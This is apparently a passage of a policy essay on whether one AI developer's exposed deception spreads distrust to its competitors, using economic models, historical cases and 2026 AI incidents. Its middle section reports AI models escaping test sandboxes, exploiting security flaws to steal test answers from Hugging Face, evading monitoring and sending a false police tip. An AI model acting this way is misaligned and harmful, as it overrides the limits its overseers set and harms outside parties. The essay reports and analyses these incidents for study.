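*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993 working paper, published in a journal in 1996) models a group whose members' records are only partly visible to outsiders. Outsiders then have a reason to judge a member by the group's reputation, which would add no information if they could see the member's full record. Some visibility is still needed, because members would have no selfish reason to behave well if outsiders could see nothing of their records.

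In his model, some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists cheat when it benefits them. A customer can trust a supplier with valuable work or offer a safer job that is worth less to both of them. Before deciding, the customer checks the supplier's record, but the check does not always reveal past cheating.

Suppose that 30% of suppliers are honest, 10% always cheat and 60% are opportunists, and that a check catches half of those who have cheated. All numbers in this example are illustrative. As long as the opportunists don't cheat, about 94% of suppliers with clean-looking records are trustworthy, so a customer who wants to be at least 80% sure will trust them.

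The opportunists don't cheat because being trusted is worth more to them. Suppose trusted work pays a supplier 1 more per year than the safer job, cheating brings in an extra 0.3 per year, and each supplier values next year's income at 80% of this year's. An opportunist who starts cheating and never stops gains 1.5 in total but expects to lose 2, because customers who discover the cheating offer only the safer job.

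Suppose that cheating becomes so profitable for one year that every opportunist does it, and that conditions then return to normal. In the simplest version of the model, customers are as likely to catch a supplier who has cheated once as one who has cheated ten times, so an opportunist who has cheated once has no reason to stop. A tenth of suppliers leave each year and newcomers with clean records replace them, but customers cannot tell who is new. Even if all the new opportunists were honest, only 53% of suppliers with clean-looking records would be trustworthy in the first year after the shock, and the figure would not pass 80% until the tenth year.

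An opportunist who arrives in that first year would therefore have to stay honest for nine years before anyone offered trusted work. Cheating still brings in 1.5, but the expected loss from discovery has fallen to about 0.34, so the newcomer cheats. The next year's newcomers face the same choice. New cheats keep replacing the old ones, so trust never returns, even after everyone who took part in the original bad year has left.

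This result assumes that customers see individual records imperfectly and do not know who was around in the bad year. It also assumes that suppliers leave slowly, cheats never reform, and evidence of old offences never disappears. The result also depends on how sure customers must be before they trust a supplier. If they needed to be only 60% sure, they could trust clean records again in the third year. A newcomer would then expect to lose 1.6 by cheating, slightly more than the 1.5 it would gain, and trust could recover.

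Tirole also shows why a short crackdown can fail. One year of enforced honesty leaves most of the old cheats in place, so customers remain suspicious and cheating resumes. In a version of the model where a firm's workers have let quality slip, the firm may have to replace its whole workforce, including the honest workers, to recover.

The shock in the model is much larger than a single deception. With the numbers above, about a quarter of all suppliers would have to cheat in the same year before customers stopped trusting clean records. The model explains how distrust can outlast the people who caused it, but not why one exposed deceiver would cause it. It also assumes that customers know how common each type of supplier is. Real outsiders don't know this, so they may treat one exposure as evidence about the whole group, as the inexperienced captor did after a single false surrender.

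### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had been cheating on emissions tests for its diesel cars. The case is a useful comparison for AI because one member of a well-known group deceived others about a safety-related test.

In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) studied how the scandal affected other German carmakers in the United States. They compared the change in these companies' sales after the scandal with the change at carmakers from other countries. If the two groups' sales would otherwise have moved in parallel, the gap that opened between them is the effect of the scandal. The researchers also modeled how buyers choose between cars, which let them separate a loss of reputation from other reasons for switching.

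They estimated that the scandal reduced the value buyers placed on the other German companies' cars by an average of $2,057 and those companies' annual sales by 34.6%. The percentage is relative to an estimate of what they would have sold without the spillover, not to the previous year's sales.

In an earlier version of the study, Bachmann and colleagues put the loss to BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart at about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Most of the loss came from damage to reputation, though a general move away from diesel also contributed. Some buyers who abandoned Volkswagen chose another German car, but too few to make up for the losses.

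The comparison with other countries' carmakers could understate the damage if the scandal made Americans suspicious of every carmaker, because the comparison group would have suffered too. It could overstate the damage if buyers moved from German cars to Japanese ones, because the comparison group would have gained. A model of buyers' choices can account for some of this switching, but its results depend on how well it describes what buyers want.

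It is also unclear how unfair the suspicion was. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes cars, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle US allegations that it had also cheated on emissions tests, though it denied them. Buyers who avoided a Mercedes diesel in 2016 may have made a reasonable guess about a company under the same pressures as Volkswagen. So the study is good evidence that an exposed deception lowers trust in similar companies, but weaker evidence that those companies are honest.

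### The CIA's vaccination ruse

Before US forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, the CIA wanted proof that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city, hoping to collect DNA from children in the compound. The health workers he hired gave children vaccines and did not know about the espionage. The Guardian revealed the plan on 11 July 2011.

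The CIA's use of vaccination visits as cover is the closest civilian parallel to a false surrender. Families let vaccinators in because they believe the visit is medical, and the CIA used that belief to gather intelligence on someone it meant to capture or kill. Most of the people who later lost trust, and most of the vaccinators they distrusted, had nothing to do with the operation.

The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that vaccines were a foreign plot to sterilise Muslims. After the disclosure, they stepped up their propaganda and cited Afridi as proof that vaccinators could be spies. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured the combined effect of the disclosure and this propaganda, using a household survey covering 18,795 young children. To avoid relying on parents' memories, the study counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer could confirm it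 on a vaccination card.

The study compares children born after the disclosure with older children whose parents had already decided about vaccines by then. It tests whether the difference between these groups was larger in districts where Islamist parties had won more votes in 2008, since parents there were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's claims. Before the disclosure, the gap in vaccination rates between districts with more and less Islamist support had not been widening, which makes the comparison more credible.

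After the disclosure, vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39%, depending on the vaccine, in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to those at the 10th. Rates fell even for vaccines against diseases that had played no part in the ruse, including polio and measles. The fall was larger for girls, who were the particular focus of the sterilisation rumours. Where Islamist support was low, children of the same age were about as likely to have been vaccinated after the disclosure as before it.

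A shortage of vaccinators does not seem to explain the result. The number of vaccination drives changed similarly in both kinds of district, and the children in the main sample were all born before a campaign of violence against health workers began in July 2012. That violence may, however, have contributed to another finding, that polio cases rose more in districts with strong Islamist support. The data on cases include 2014, by which time attackers had been killing vaccinators for two years.

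The killings are relevant to premise 3 because people who should have been safe lost their protection after someone else abused the trust placed in them. But the Taliban opposed vaccination before the ruse and may have used the ruse as an excuse, much as fighters use stories of false surrender to justify killing prisoners.

Knowing about the ruse was apparently not enough to make parents refuse vaccines. Pakistan's mainstream media covered the story widely, yet vaccination fell more where people relied on religious leaders, relatives or traditional gatherings for news, and where more people both supported the Taliban and got their news from religious leaders. These comparisons rely on a 2013 survey, taken after the ruse, so the ruse could have changed some of the answers. Still, the comparisons suggest that an exposed deception does much more damage when an organised group uses it to confirm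 an existing suspicion.

Vaccination rates also recovered somewhat among children born after mid-2012, when vaccinators began to involve religious leaders and show hesitant parents religious rulings that vaccines were safe and permissible. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest this outreach as one explanation but did not test it. Whatever the cause, the recovery does not support the claim that a single abuse of a protective sign must do permanent harm.

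### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies feared that the public would blame all of them for any accident. In response, the industry's American trade association introduced a programme called Responsible Care from late 1989. Companies opened their plants to visitors, told local officials about the risks and coordinated their response to emergencies.

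Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested whether the fear was justified and whether the programme helped. They examined the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. For each accident, they compared every other company's share price five days later with the price they would have expected without the accident.

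Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible once the programme began. Over the whole period, an average accident cost the company responsible about 1.4%. One disaster seems to have changed how investors interpreted later, much smaller accidents at other companies.

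Share prices are an indirect measure of trust. Investors may have thought that the other companies were safe but would still face stricter regulation. Accidents also differ from lies, although an accident can reveal that managers neglected safety. And the programme was not the only thing that changed between the late 1980s and the 1990s. Barnett and King found no clear sign that memories of Bhopal had faded, but they could not rule out every other change.

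After the programme began, accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry, but members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other companies. This suggests that investors did not treat membership as proof that a company was safer than its competitors. That was sensible, because the programme had no outside certification and earlier studies had found that members did not cut pollution any faster than other companies.

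Responsible Care therefore seems to have reduced suspicion without making its members cleaner. This helps the companies but not necessarily the public, which may need to be suspicious. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, Andrew King argues that self-regulation will fulfil its potential only if stakeholders reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones.

### When competitors gain instead

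Customers who leave a deceiver need another supplier, so a competitor can gain overall if it wins more business from them than it loses to suspicion of the whole group. Economists call this a contrast or competitive effect, and it counteracts spillover in every market where customers can switch.

The other German carmakers gained some of Volkswagen's customers but lost more from the damage to their own reputations. In Pakistan, practitioners outside the discredited profession gained patients. Parents in districts with strong Islamist support became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor and more likely to use informal medicine, such as spiritual healers and homeopaths. They also relied more on traditional birth attendants.

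Switching does not always help the obvious competitor. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall. But a 1992 study of bankruptcies by the economists Larry Lang and René Stulz found that competitors' share value fell by about 1% on average but rose in industries with a few large firms and little debt. A bankruptcy is not a deception, so this shows only that bad news about one company can help its competitors when there are few of them to divide its customers.

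### How frontier developers compare

Suspicion spreads most easily between companies that seem alike, and frontier developers are alike in ways that matter for safety. They build similar models, compete to release them quickly and publish similar safety frameworks. Several have also weakened the same kind of promise to pause. If one of them faked a test result to avoid delaying a release, outsiders would have good reason to wonder whether others under the same pressure had done the same.

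Frontier AI developers have clearer individual records than the suppliers in Tirole's model, at least in some respects. There are only a few of them, and everyone can tell which ones existed at the time of a scandal, so a new company would not automatically inherit the blame. Outsiders can also test a released model, but they depend much more on a company's word about its internal safeguards. A lie about those safeguards is therefore likely to damage trust in other developers more than a lie about what a released model can do.

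Developers also share public commitments and evaluators. Six developers signed the White House accord, and an exposed lie by one could make people doubt the other five's commitment to it. If a developer secretly gave METR a specially cautious version of its model to test, readers might doubt METR's findings about every other company, even if METR had done nothing wrong. Pakistani parents similarly turned away vaccinators who had never worked for the CIA.

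Pakistan's experience suggests that the response also depends on who spreads the news. AI developers have many critics, and some would use a proven deception to argue that no company's safety claims should be believed. Others, such as the Midas Project, examine companies one at a time, which makes it easier to see which company did what.

One developer's deception is most likely to make its competitors look better to business customers, who can leave a developer they distrust and sign with another. Because there are so few frontier developers, each could gain a lot from a competitor's disgrace. Governments can't switch in this way, because they have to decide how to treat the whole industry. When the US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. An honest AI developer could therefore win customers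 from an exposed competitor and still face stricter rules because of what that competitor did.

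## Whether doubts about one AI developer have spread to others

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, officials spent four months responding, sometimes to OpenAI alone and sometimes to the whole industry. Their responses come closest to testing whether suspicion of one AI developer spreads to others (premise 2) and whether people then withdraw their restraint (premise 3). The test is imperfect, partly because it began with an accident rather than a proven deception.

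### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not yet know which model had powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent had run on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

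OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers, and had cut the test environment off from the internet except for a server that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to take the answers from its database.

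OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. California's lawyers later wrote that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's staff noticed the activity without realising that the agents had escaped. But someone who read only the first could easily have overestimated how well OpenAI's monitoring worked.

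### How officials responded

| Date in 2026 | Response | Directed at | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | All large developers | Loss of control |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI | OpenAI | Harm |
| By late September | California investigates the incident and subpoenas OpenAI | OpenAI | Harm |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Risk to consumers |
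| 9 October | The White House task force demands incident reports | All AI companies | Harm and late reporting |
| 14 October | The FTC sends subpoenas | OpenAI and Anthropic | Harm and possible deception |
| 14 October | Eight states sue | OpenAI | Deception and harm |
| 16 November | California sues | OpenAI | Deception and harm |

The 3 August letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent on behalf of 15 states, relies on public reporting. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and privacy laws. They told it to keep its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of test that had led to the attack. They did not accuse OpenAI of lying about safety, and they did not mention the intrusions by Anthropic's models that Anthropic had disclosed four days earlier. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes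 all the signatories as Republicans and notes that Republican attorneys general had challenged OpenAI over its nonprofit status in May.

California's investigation began with the incident itself, but the California Attorney General's Office said in its subpoena announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. In November it sued only OpenAI. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, although it "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

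These are allegations, not findings. If people at OpenAI knew that agents were escaping and approved the assurances anyway, the company engaged in deceptive safety signalling. If they missed the signs, the assurances were careless, and the state would have a stronger case about harm than about deliberate deception.

The suits that eight states filed on 14 October mostly concern a different kind of safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be too agreeable, which can lead it to reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Six of the eight states had signed the August letter.

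Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply, which defended the company's protections for young users and asked for policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Whatever the merits of that request, a company under suspicion benefits if officials scrutinize its competitors too. Scrutiny can therefore spread because the accused company encourages it, even if nobody trusts the others less.

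The FTC's inquiry covered several developers from the start. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News) reports that the agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, the day after six developers signed the White House accord. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes subpoenas of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

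The request for marketing material suggests that the agency is interested in what the companies told customers as well as what their models did. Brinsa (2026) explains in the commentary *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the FTC can treat a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. That test does not require intent, so a claim made by honest mistake could count as deceptive.

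### One company's report and a demand on everyone

The task force's demand of 9 October is the clearest case of one developer's conduct burdening all developers. Anthropic had told the government about incidents that it discovered in late September. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and that the department processed none of them.

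Another Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was flagged as spam and that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The task force responded by telling every AI company to disclose incidents immediately and repair any damage. It said this was "not optional" but named no penalty. Officials had until then largely left such reporting to the companies, so they became somewhat stricter with the whole industry because of what one company had done.

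But Anthropic had reported the incidents itself. The task force called the models' use of government systems "fraudulent" and objected to delay, but did not accuse Anthropic of lying to it. We also don't know that officials trusted the other companies any less. They may have concluded that similar incidents could happen at other developers, which would be a reason to require reports even from companies they believed.

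### Why the sequence cannot prove spillover

To show spillover, we would need evidence that people trusted other developers less because of OpenAI. The other developers' own conduct is an obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic disclosed its first intrusions on 30 July, only nine days after the public learned of OpenAI's incident. From then on, an official who distrusted Anthropic could have been reacting to Anthropic's own conduct.

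According to Brinsa, by late September the two companies and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed their guardrails, escaped test environments or tried to evade monitoring. Most are not known to have caused real harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Still, they gave officials reasons to investigate several developers without assuming that one developer's problems applied to the others.

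The AI Kill Switch Act is the only response in the table that falls within those nine days. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The incident therefore did not prompt them to write the bill, though it may have helped them win attention for it.

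Officials had been growing more suspicious for some time. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) describes an earlier inquiry into seven companies over the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, and *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported that several other states had subpoenaed the company. Brinsa reports that, according to officials, the FTC's current inquiry also began before OpenAI's July disclosure. If so, the disclosure could have widened the inquiry but not caused it.

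The states sued only OpenAI, although they knew by October that Anthropic's models had also attacked real systems. This is some evidence that doubts about one developer have not spread widely to others. However, the states had been investigating ChatGPT for months, and a state can distrust several companies but start with the one it has the most evidence against. Lawsuits are a poor measure of which companies officials trust, because officials sue those they think they can beat in court.

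Suspicion may have been able to spread most easily in the five days before OpenAI came forward. People knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not whose model it used, so every developer with a capable model was a possible culprit. Once OpenAI identified its models, outsiders no longer had to judge all these developers together. The disclosure may have protected OpenAI's competitors, at least until they began to find incidents of their own.

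### A disclosure that led to another

OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July and suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that models might have reached the internet. The company had identified three incidents by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July.

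According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of the test runs that Anthropic reviewed led to unauthorised access. The company had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment left them connected. The earliest incident was in April. Brinsa writes that two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing, so they might never have found out if Anthropic had not searched.

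Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. In October the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the government websites and other cases it considered much less severe.

Anthropic may have had selfish reasons to search, since it would have looked much worse if someone else had found the intrusions first. Even so, one developer's admission led another to reveal more than the law required. The similarity between developers that helps distrust spread can also encourage candour, because when one finds a serious fault in its tests, the others have reason to suspect the same fault in theirs.

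Candour can also reduce trust. Before 30 July, outsiders could have thought that OpenAI was unusually careless. After Anthropic's report, the fault looked more common, although Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. People who trusted developers less after reading both reports may have been correcting too high an opinion of them, rather than blaming an innocent company for another's mistake.

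### How to measure the effect

A survey experiment could separate a loss of trust caused by deception from one caused by an accident. One group would read that developer A had lied about a safety test. A second group would read that A's model had escaped during a test and that A had reported it promptly. A third group would read nothing bad about A. All three would then read the same safety report from developer B and say whether they believed it and whether they wanted an outside evaluator to check it.

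Suppose that 60% of the third group believed B's report, compared with 55% of those who had read about A's accident and 45% of those who had read about A's lie. The accident would have reduced belief in B's report by 5 percentage points and the lie by 15. That would support premise 2 and show that deception does more damage to competitors than an accident does. If the two reductions were about the same, the problem would be bad news of any kind.

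A fourth group could read about A's accident and then learn that B had searched its records and disclosed an accident of its own. This would test whether candour helps or hurts B. Some participants should be regulators, evaluators or people who buy AI systems for companies, because their decisions affect developers more directly than the general public's opinions do.

Polls from July could offer evidence about real companies if they asked about each developer by name. A fall in trust in Anthropic between 21 and 30 July would be hard to attribute to its own intrusions, which it had not yet disclosed. Pollsters would still have to allow for other news in that period, but nine days of answers would be better evidence about spillover than four months of lawsuits.

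### Withdrawal or more testing

Officials and developers have mostly asked for more AI testing. Premise 3 would be right about such testing if officials had stopped accepting voluntary tests or developers had stopped offering them. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how its models had behaved. Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access on 15 October, the day after the FTC sent its subpoenas. The White House demanded faster reports, and the developers that signed its accord have since agreed to hire auditors.

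The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show they were safe to run. Anthropic suspended its own in July, and in October it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. In each case the concern was that the tests could hurt people outside the company, not that people doubted the results.

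Legal action is more worrying for voluntary disclosure. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, OpenAI may have been hiding something, or it may have been behaving as most companies do when they expect a lawsuit. Either way, a developer that sees a competitor's admissions appear in a complaint has a reason to make fewer of its own.

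Evaluators could face a similar problem. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported on 30 September that the inquiry extended to METR. Brinsa says the FTC planned to ask METR for information, which does not mean the agency suspected METR of anything. But a developer may hesitate to show an evaluator its internal records if a regulator can then demand the evaluator's files. This risk did not stop Anthropic from opening its offices to METR two weeks after the 30 September report.

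## Where the comparison with combatants breaks down

After the incidents of 2026, officials mostly asked for more AI testing, whereas a captor who stops trusting white flags may stop taking prisoners. This contrast bears on the second half of premise 4, which is that safety statements support testing and disclosure just as signs of surrender support quarter. Outsiders often have to rely on what developers tell them. But a company that publishes a safety report is in a very different position from a soldier with a white flag, in some ways that weaken the argument and others that strengthen it.

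### Strangers and named companies

A captor usually knows only which army the people under a white flag belong to. If others in that army have faked surrender, he has little choice but to judge these people by the group. But anyone can tell AI developers apart and compare what each has said with what happened later. This weakens premise 2, because outsiders who catch one developer lying can distrust that developer and still believe the rest.

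However, knowing who lied doesn't tell outsiders why. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that competition is fierce enough to make half of all developers mislead people about safety, and an 80% chance that it is milder and only 5% do. For the official, the chance that any given developer is misleading people is then 14%. If an investigation finds that developer A has done so, the chance that competition is fierce rises to about 71%. The chance that developer B is misleading people rises to about 37%, although nobody has learned anything about B itself. If the official had thought that honesty depended only on each company's own managers, the figure for B would have stayed at 14%. A good record can therefore protect an honest developer when outsiders blame a competitor's deception on its character, but it offers less protection when they blame pressures that both companies face.

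### Time to look again

A captor may have to decide in seconds, while an evaluator can repeat a test, ask for more records or wait. The captor in the earlier example loses 9 by accepting a fake surrender and 1 by refusing a genuine one, so he refuses when he is less than 90% sure. If he can also run a perfect check at a loss of 0.3, he accepts without checking when he is more than about 97% sure, refuses when he is less than 30% sure, and checks in between. If his trust falls from 98% to 80%, he starts checking surrenders, whereas without the check he would start refusing them.

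Premise 1 is therefore weaker where checking is easy, because restraint no longer depends mainly on belief. Premise 3 is also weaker, because people who lose trust will ask for proof before they withdraw, as officials mostly did in 2026.

This depends on how many fakes the check catches. If it misses half of them, a captor who is 80% sure that a surrender is genuine loses 1.2 on average by checking, but only 0.8 by refusing. Checks on safety claims are often imperfect, because a model may recognise a test or a company's records may be incomplete. An evaluator also usually needs the developer's permission for access to the company, so the check that could replace trust may itself be part of a voluntary arrangement.

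Captors are not always rushed either, so the difference in time to check is one of degree. During the Falklands War of 1982, the head of the British army's legal services advised that if some Argentines surrendered while others kept firing, British troops could stay in their positions and tell those surrendering to come to them.

### Claims that come in degrees

According to the ICRC, surrender is a unilateral act and always unconditional, so a soldier who reserves the right to resume fighting has not surrendered. A developer's claims are less absolute. It may say that a risk is low or that its tests found no sign of a dangerous ability, and it may later revise either claim. This makes it harder for outsiders to agree that a claim was false, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Premise 2 therefore applies less often, because it requires an exposed abuse and many suspected abuses will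 remain disputed. These disputed cases can still create suspicion, as false rumours do in war.

Signs of surrender are also vaguer than they seem. France's manual on the law of armed conflict lists waving a white flag as a way to surrender, while Canada's code of conduct warns that a white flag may not mean surrender. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute point out in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* that the law obliges soldiers to accept a surrender but gives them no comprehensive guidance on which signals count. Still, a captor's doubts usually end within minutes, when the enemy comes forward or opens fire, whereas a dispute about a safety claim can go on for years.

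A captor also has only two choices, to shoot or to hold his fire, while someone who reads a safety report can discount it, treating a "very low" risk as if it were "low". Discounting is milder than the withdrawal in premise 3, but it still harms honest developers. If readers discount every report, a developer whose risk really is low has to write "very low" to be understood. Once readers notice developers doing this, they will discount reports even more.

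### Who pays for a mistake

A captor who believes a false surrender may die, but a business that believes a false safety claim may lose very little, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never dealt with the developer. Suppose an unsafe model would cause a loss of 9, of which the customer would bear only 0.9, and the customer would lose 1 by turning down a safe model. The customer will buy if the claim has more than a 47% chance of being true, although the public would want that chance to be above 90%.

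After a deception, customers may therefore carry on as before, which weakens premise 3. This is good for honest developers but bad for everyone else, since the people who could refuse an unsafe model have too little reason to do so. Soldiers, by contrast, have too little reason to accept a surrender, because they bear the danger of accepting it while their army gets most of the benefit.

However, the law of perfidy does not require the deceived person to be the victim. Price's article on perfidy in cyberspace discusses an example from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. A military unit emails the enemy that it will surrender at a certain place in a few days, then ambushes the soldiers sent to accept. The ambush is illegal even if none of those soldiers knew about the email, because the email deceived whoever sent them. A government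 that lets the public use a model because it believed a false safety report is in a similar position to the officer who sent the soldiers. The government also has to answer to the public, so it has more reason than a customer to become suspicious.

### A small group of competitors

Unlike soldiers, who gain nothing when the enemy catches a comrade faking surrender, an honest AI developer may win customers when a competitor is caught lying, so deception does not necessarily harm every honest developer. If those customers are worth more to the honest developer than the trust it loses, it will have little reason to help restore confidence in the industry's safety reports. Competitors also have a motive to expose a liar and the expertise to do it, though the same motive could lead them to make false accusations.

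The small number of frontier developers strengthens premise 2. One deceiver is a negligible share of an army of 100,000, but 17% of the six companies that signed the White House accord. Suppose an official initially estimates that 2% of developers deceive people, and gives that estimate as much weight as if it came from observing six companies. One exposed deceiver raises the estimate to 16%, whereas the captor's estimate, based on 100 past surrenders, rose only from 2% to 3%.

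But a suspicious official could investigate the other five companies one at a time, which no captor could do with an army. A small group may lose trust quickly, but it may also regain it quickly if someone has the power to check each member.

### The duty to spare prisoners

Premise 3 describes how captors behave after an enemy abuses a sign of surrender, but the law of war forbids that behavior. In the *Third Geneva Convention* (1949), states promise to respect its rules "in all circumstances". Article 13 bans reprisals against prisoners. A reprisal is a normally illegal act that one side commits to make the other stop breaking the law.

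Other rules extend this protection to people whom nobody has captured yet. *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* (Henckaerts, 2005) summarizes the findings of a study of the unwritten rules that bind all states. Under these rules, each side must obey the law even if the other does not. The ban on attacking people who surrender makes no exception for an army that has cheated before. The rules also ban collective punishment, so captors may not punish one group of soldiers for what another group did.

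Suppose three soldiers fake a surrender and open fire. They lose their protection when they attack, and the captors may shoot back. The captors may also approach the next white flag with more suspicion, but the law still forbids them to kill the next people who surrender. The law therefore permits the loss of belief described in premise 2 but not the response described in premise 3.

In the Marine Corps Association's *Give No Quarter?*, a fictional training problem that military lawyers wrote for Marine officers, the reader commands a company that is about to raid a terrorist camp. On an earlier raid, three members of the group pretended to surrender and then shot at the Americans who came to capture them, although many others have surrendered sincerely. The senior commander has ordered Marines not to intentionally shoot anyone who surrenders. A worried platoon commander asks why, given the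 earlier deception, his men can't fire across the whole camp even if they hit people who are surrendering. The reader has five minutes to answer him and suggest tactics.

The platoon commander reasons as premise 3 predicts, but his orders forbid the response he has in mind. He can still change how his men approach people who surrender. *The Soldier's Rules*, a US Army training text, similarly tells soldiers to be cautious when enemies come forward to surrender, and that any order not to accept surrender is unlawful. These texts are evidence of what American troops learn, but not of what they do under fire.

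A legal duty can change behaviour without changing what anyone believes. The soldier who feels only a tenth of the harm of refusing a real surrender has to be about 99% sure that a surrender is genuine before he accepts it. If he also expects a punishment equal to a loss of 5 for shooting someone who was really surrendering, he needs to be only 64% sure. If soldiers really expect that punishment, their army can keep taking prisoners after a false surrender that would otherwise have made them stop.

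### Whether the law of war still rests on reciprocity

If soldiers always did their duty, premise 3 would be false in war. Whether they do so regardless of the enemy's conduct is part of a longer argument about reciprocity. The US Army and Marine Corps tell their troops to obey the law even when the enemy breaks it, but acknowledge that reciprocity may play an important role in encouraging compliance.

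The older law of war was openly reciprocal. Watts (2009), in *Reciprocity and the Law of War*, argues that the existing law derives from rules that depended on reciprocity. The Lieber Code of 1863 allowed reprisals under certain conditions, and later treaties often applied only if every state in the war had joined them. White, in *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium*, adds that reciprocal systems sustained restraint long before the Geneva Conventions, and thinks that efforts to strengthen respect for the law today should draw on those systems.

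In 1949, states removed these overt forms of reciprocity from the Geneva Conventions. The international lawyer Theodor Meron called the wider change the "humanization" of the law of war. On this view, states now owe people humane treatment because those people are human, regardless of what their own army has done. According to the ICRC, reciprocity can affect whether a treaty applies between two states, but not whether they must respect it.

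The political scientist Bryan Peeler, in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* (2019), thinks the change has been overstated. He argues that states moved reciprocity into the rules that determine which wars and which fighters a treaty covers. A government can then accept an unconditional duty towards prisoners of war while denying that a particular enemy qualifies for that status. His example in *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (Articles of War, 2025) is the 1977 Protocols, where the United States and Britain objected to giving irregular fighters prisoner-of-war status without any guarantee that those fighters would reciprocate.

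Peeler also argues that governments use reciprocity as a strategy whatever the treaties require. His main evidence is a comparison of two American wars against enemies that did not follow the law. In Vietnam, the United States gave captured Viet Cong fighters prisoner-of-war status. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it denied that status to captured Taliban and al-Qaeda members, partly on the grounds that they did not obey the law.

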